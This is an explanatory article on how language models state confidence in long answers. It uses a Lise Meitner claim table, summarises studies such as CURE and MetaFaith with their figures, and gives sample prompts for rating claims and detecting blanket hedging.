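| Lise Meitner was born in Vienna. | 98% | Keep |
| Lise Meitner was born in 1878. | 95% | Keep |
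| Lise Meitner fled Germany in 1938. | 95% | Keep |
| Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained how a nucleus can split. | 97% | Keep |
| Lise Meitner died in Stockholm. | 55% | Drop, flag or look up |
| Lise Meitner died in 1968. | 90% | Keep |

The average is 88%, which hides the weak claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is only 42%. Removing the claim about Stockholm raises the chance that every claim is true to 77%.

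The user can drop the weak claim ("She died in 1968"), flag it ("She died in 1968, possibly in Stockholm") or look it up and find that she died in Cambridge, England. Dropping it is enough if nobody needs to know where she died, and flagging it suits a reader who can check.

*LoVeC* (2025) distinguishes confidence per claim from confidence per sentence. Rating sentences is simpler, but if a sentence gives both the place and the year of Meitner's death, a single rating would not show which was doubtful.

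One prompt can ask for both the answer and the list:

> Answer in at most four sentences. Then list every factual claim in your answer on its own line, in at most 15 words, with names in place of pronouns. End each line with the chance that the claim is true, from 0% to 100%.

The user should check the list against the answer, because the model may leave out a claim. For an important answer, rating the claims in a new conversation is better, since models overrate answers that appear to be their own.

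### How well the figures separate true claims from false ones

In an early paper on long answers, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) called a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", then rewarded it for text that led to calibrated answers.

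More recent work rates the claims directly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence for each, so that software could drop those below a threshold. Their method, CURE, trains confidence and accuracy in separate stages. In the accuracy stage, each claim earns 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus a fixed cost of 0.6. If a claim has a chance p of being true, then:

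average reward for including the claim = p − 0.6

Adding a claim therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. Without the deduction, the model could raise its reward by adding doubtful claims.

When Liu and Wang instead rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the confidence figures ended up above 0.9. One reason is that most claims became correct as training went on, which made high confidence a safe choice. Another is that this kind of training compares whole replies that make different claims, so differences in accuracy obscure differences in calibration. CURE's confidence stage avoids the second problem by comparing replies that make the same claims with different confidence figures.

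In biographies, the share of claims that a fact-checking system could support rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The "39.9%" in the abstract is the relative gain over a rival method, which reached 47.1%. But the confidence figures were no better than the original model's token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.676 compared with 0.691 and a calibration error of 0.189 compared with 0.124. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration to uniformly low confidence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because uniform figures would have an AUROC of 0.5.

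On FactBench, a broader test of long answers, CURE raised AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667. A false claim would still receive higher confidence than a true one in about a third of pairs, so a confidence threshold would remove many true claims along with the false ones.

Asking for the answer several times requires only prompting, but it can miss weak claims because a model may repeat the same error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that the two models it tested often did this, which made agreement between samples a poor substitute for stated confidence. A fixed average of agreement and stated confidence did not work reliably across both models. Del and colleagues had more success with such an average, but mostly on multiple-choice questions, so it needs testing on claims from long answers before anyone relies on it.

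Calibration may also worsen as an answer goes on. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the calibration error of uncorrected token probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Stated confidence may behave differently, but a test set should include both early and late claims.

### Matching the words to the model's own uncertainty

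So far, a good confidence figure has meant one that matches the facts. Some researchers instead study faithful expression, which means that the certainty of the wording matches the model's own confidence. Suppose a model says Meitner died in Stockholm in 18 of 20 samples, so its own confidence is about 90%. "She almost certainly died in Stockholm" is then faithful, even though she didn't die there. "She probably died in Stockholm" would be less faithful but would mislead a reader less.

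Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness as follows:

faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness of the wording − the model's own confidence|

A language model rated the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1, and confidence was the share of 20 further samples that agreed with the claim. If "almost certainly" counts as 0.92 and "probably" as 0.69, the two sentences about Stockholm score 0.98 and 0.79.

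The researchers scored each model by sorting its answers into ten confidence groups and weighting the groups equally. If every group contains answers, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its wording fits only the high-confidence groups. A model whose expressed certainty is random scores about 0.67.

They tested 16 models on ten sets of mostly short questions about facts, science, maths and other subjects. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions for each question set, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, still below the score for random wording.

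MetaFaith is a way of writing better instructions. A master prompt asks a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the experiments, to write ten system prompts according to one of three strategies. They tell the answering model to reflect on its uncertainty first, tell it that it has a keen sense of its own confidence, or combine that claim with a list of phrases and their probabilities. A user could write a short version of the last kind by hand:

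> You have an accurate sense of how sure you are of each claim. Match your wording to it, for example "almost certain" for 92%, "likely" for 71%, "about even" for 51% and "unlikely" for 21%.

The combined strategy raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a simple instruction to hedge, with little effect on accuracy. The largest relative gain was 61%. The table shows results on PopQA, with a range where the two prompt-writing models gave different results:

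| Model | Simple instruction | List of phrases only | Claim of self-awareness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Each ingredient alone produced at least half of the gain. Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of response sets and preferred MetaFaith's to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

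The average scores can't show whether MetaFaith made models hedge the right claims or just hedge more. A model that hedged every claim equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score about 0.75, as high as the best result in the table. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help distinguish these two explanations.

Liu and colleagues also found that methods designed to match confidence to the facts can reduce faithfulness. They tested three of these methods with four models on four question sets. SAR, which gives more weight to the relevant tokens when estimating uncertainty, cut faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. FaR, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut them to 0.17–0.29. Temperature scaling did much less harm, lowering the score in five of the 16 combinations of model and question set and raising it in eight.

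The two goals can conflict, as the Stockholm example shows, but the measure probably exaggerates the damage. If all ten confidence groups contain answers, no wording can bring the score for a one-claim answer below about 0.2. SAR's scores must therefore partly reflect confidence values that fell into only a few groups.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that shares two authors with MetaFaith. The team changed the measure because empty groups made it unstable, then applied the revised version to each step of the reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. MetaFaith's prompt improved accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged. The result also depended on how the team measured internal confidence. Decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but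 only 0.10 with one based on repeated samples.

Matching the facts is the better goal for someone who needs to know whether a claim is true. Faithful wording is still useful when there are no known answers to test against, because it can at least show that the model would often have given a different answer.

### Thirty models compared

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest comparison of stated and internal confidence. It covers 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The paper uses "linguistic confidence" to mean a score from 0 to 10 that the models gave, rather than hedges in their wording.

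On eight tasks with fixed options, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. The researchers measured the correlation between internal and stated confidence, how far apart they were, and the calibration error of the stated score. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, so one kind of confidence explains about 2% of the variation in the other.

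| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests, did significantly worse on distance and calibration, but the difference in correlation was not significant. A weak correlation does not prove that the stated score is the faulty one, since Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities.

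For two sets of open questions, the researchers sampled five answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups (semantic entropy). Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between stated confidence and agreement among the answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA and from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. The prompts attached random confidence scores to the example answers, which may have taught the models that the score had little to do with the answer.

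Irrelevant remarks also changed the scores. In three models, praise before the question raised average stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 and lowered its correlation with internal confidence from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and nonsense sentences had similar but smaller effects. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues advise against using stated confidence to make fine distinctions when the scores cluster at 9 and 10. More varied scores can help rank answers, but variety alone does not make the scores calibrated.

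### When hedging becomes useless

A model can also make the opposite mistake and hedge everything. If every sentence of a biography contains "may", "reportedly" or "it is possible that", the reader cannot tell which facts to check. Such hedging doesn't necessarily reflect doubt. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46 versus 0.80), but one measure of its internal confidence was higher (0.89 versus 0.84).

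To detect blanket hedging, a user can check a sample of claims and compare those with and without a hedge:

value of the hedges = share of plain claims that are true − share of hedged claims that are true

If 54 of 60 plain claims and 20 of 40 hedged ones are true, accuracy is 90% for plain claims and 50% for hedged ones. That 40-point difference makes the hedges useful. If the difference is close to zero, the hedges don't help readers judge which claims are less likely to be true. If the model hedges everything, there are no plain claims to compare.

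Measuring discrimination within each answer is important when claims are marked with percentages. Suppose a model writes 20 claims about a famous physicist, marks them all 95% and gets 19 right. It then writes 20 claims about an obscure one, marks them all 50% and gets 10 right. The calibration error is zero, and AUROC over all 40 claims is a respectable 0.78. But AUROC within each biography is only 0.5, so the reader can tell which biography is less reliable but not which of its claims to check.

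A quicker test is to ask for a paragraph that mixes elementary facts with obscure ones. A model that hedges "Vienna is in Austria" as heavily as the date of a minor treaty is not distinguishing between them. An instruction like this one may help:

> State a claim plainly if it is at least 90% likely to be true. After any other claim, write "(check: X%)". Do not add general warnings. If you are unsure of nearly everything, say so once at the start and give only the claims you are most sure of.
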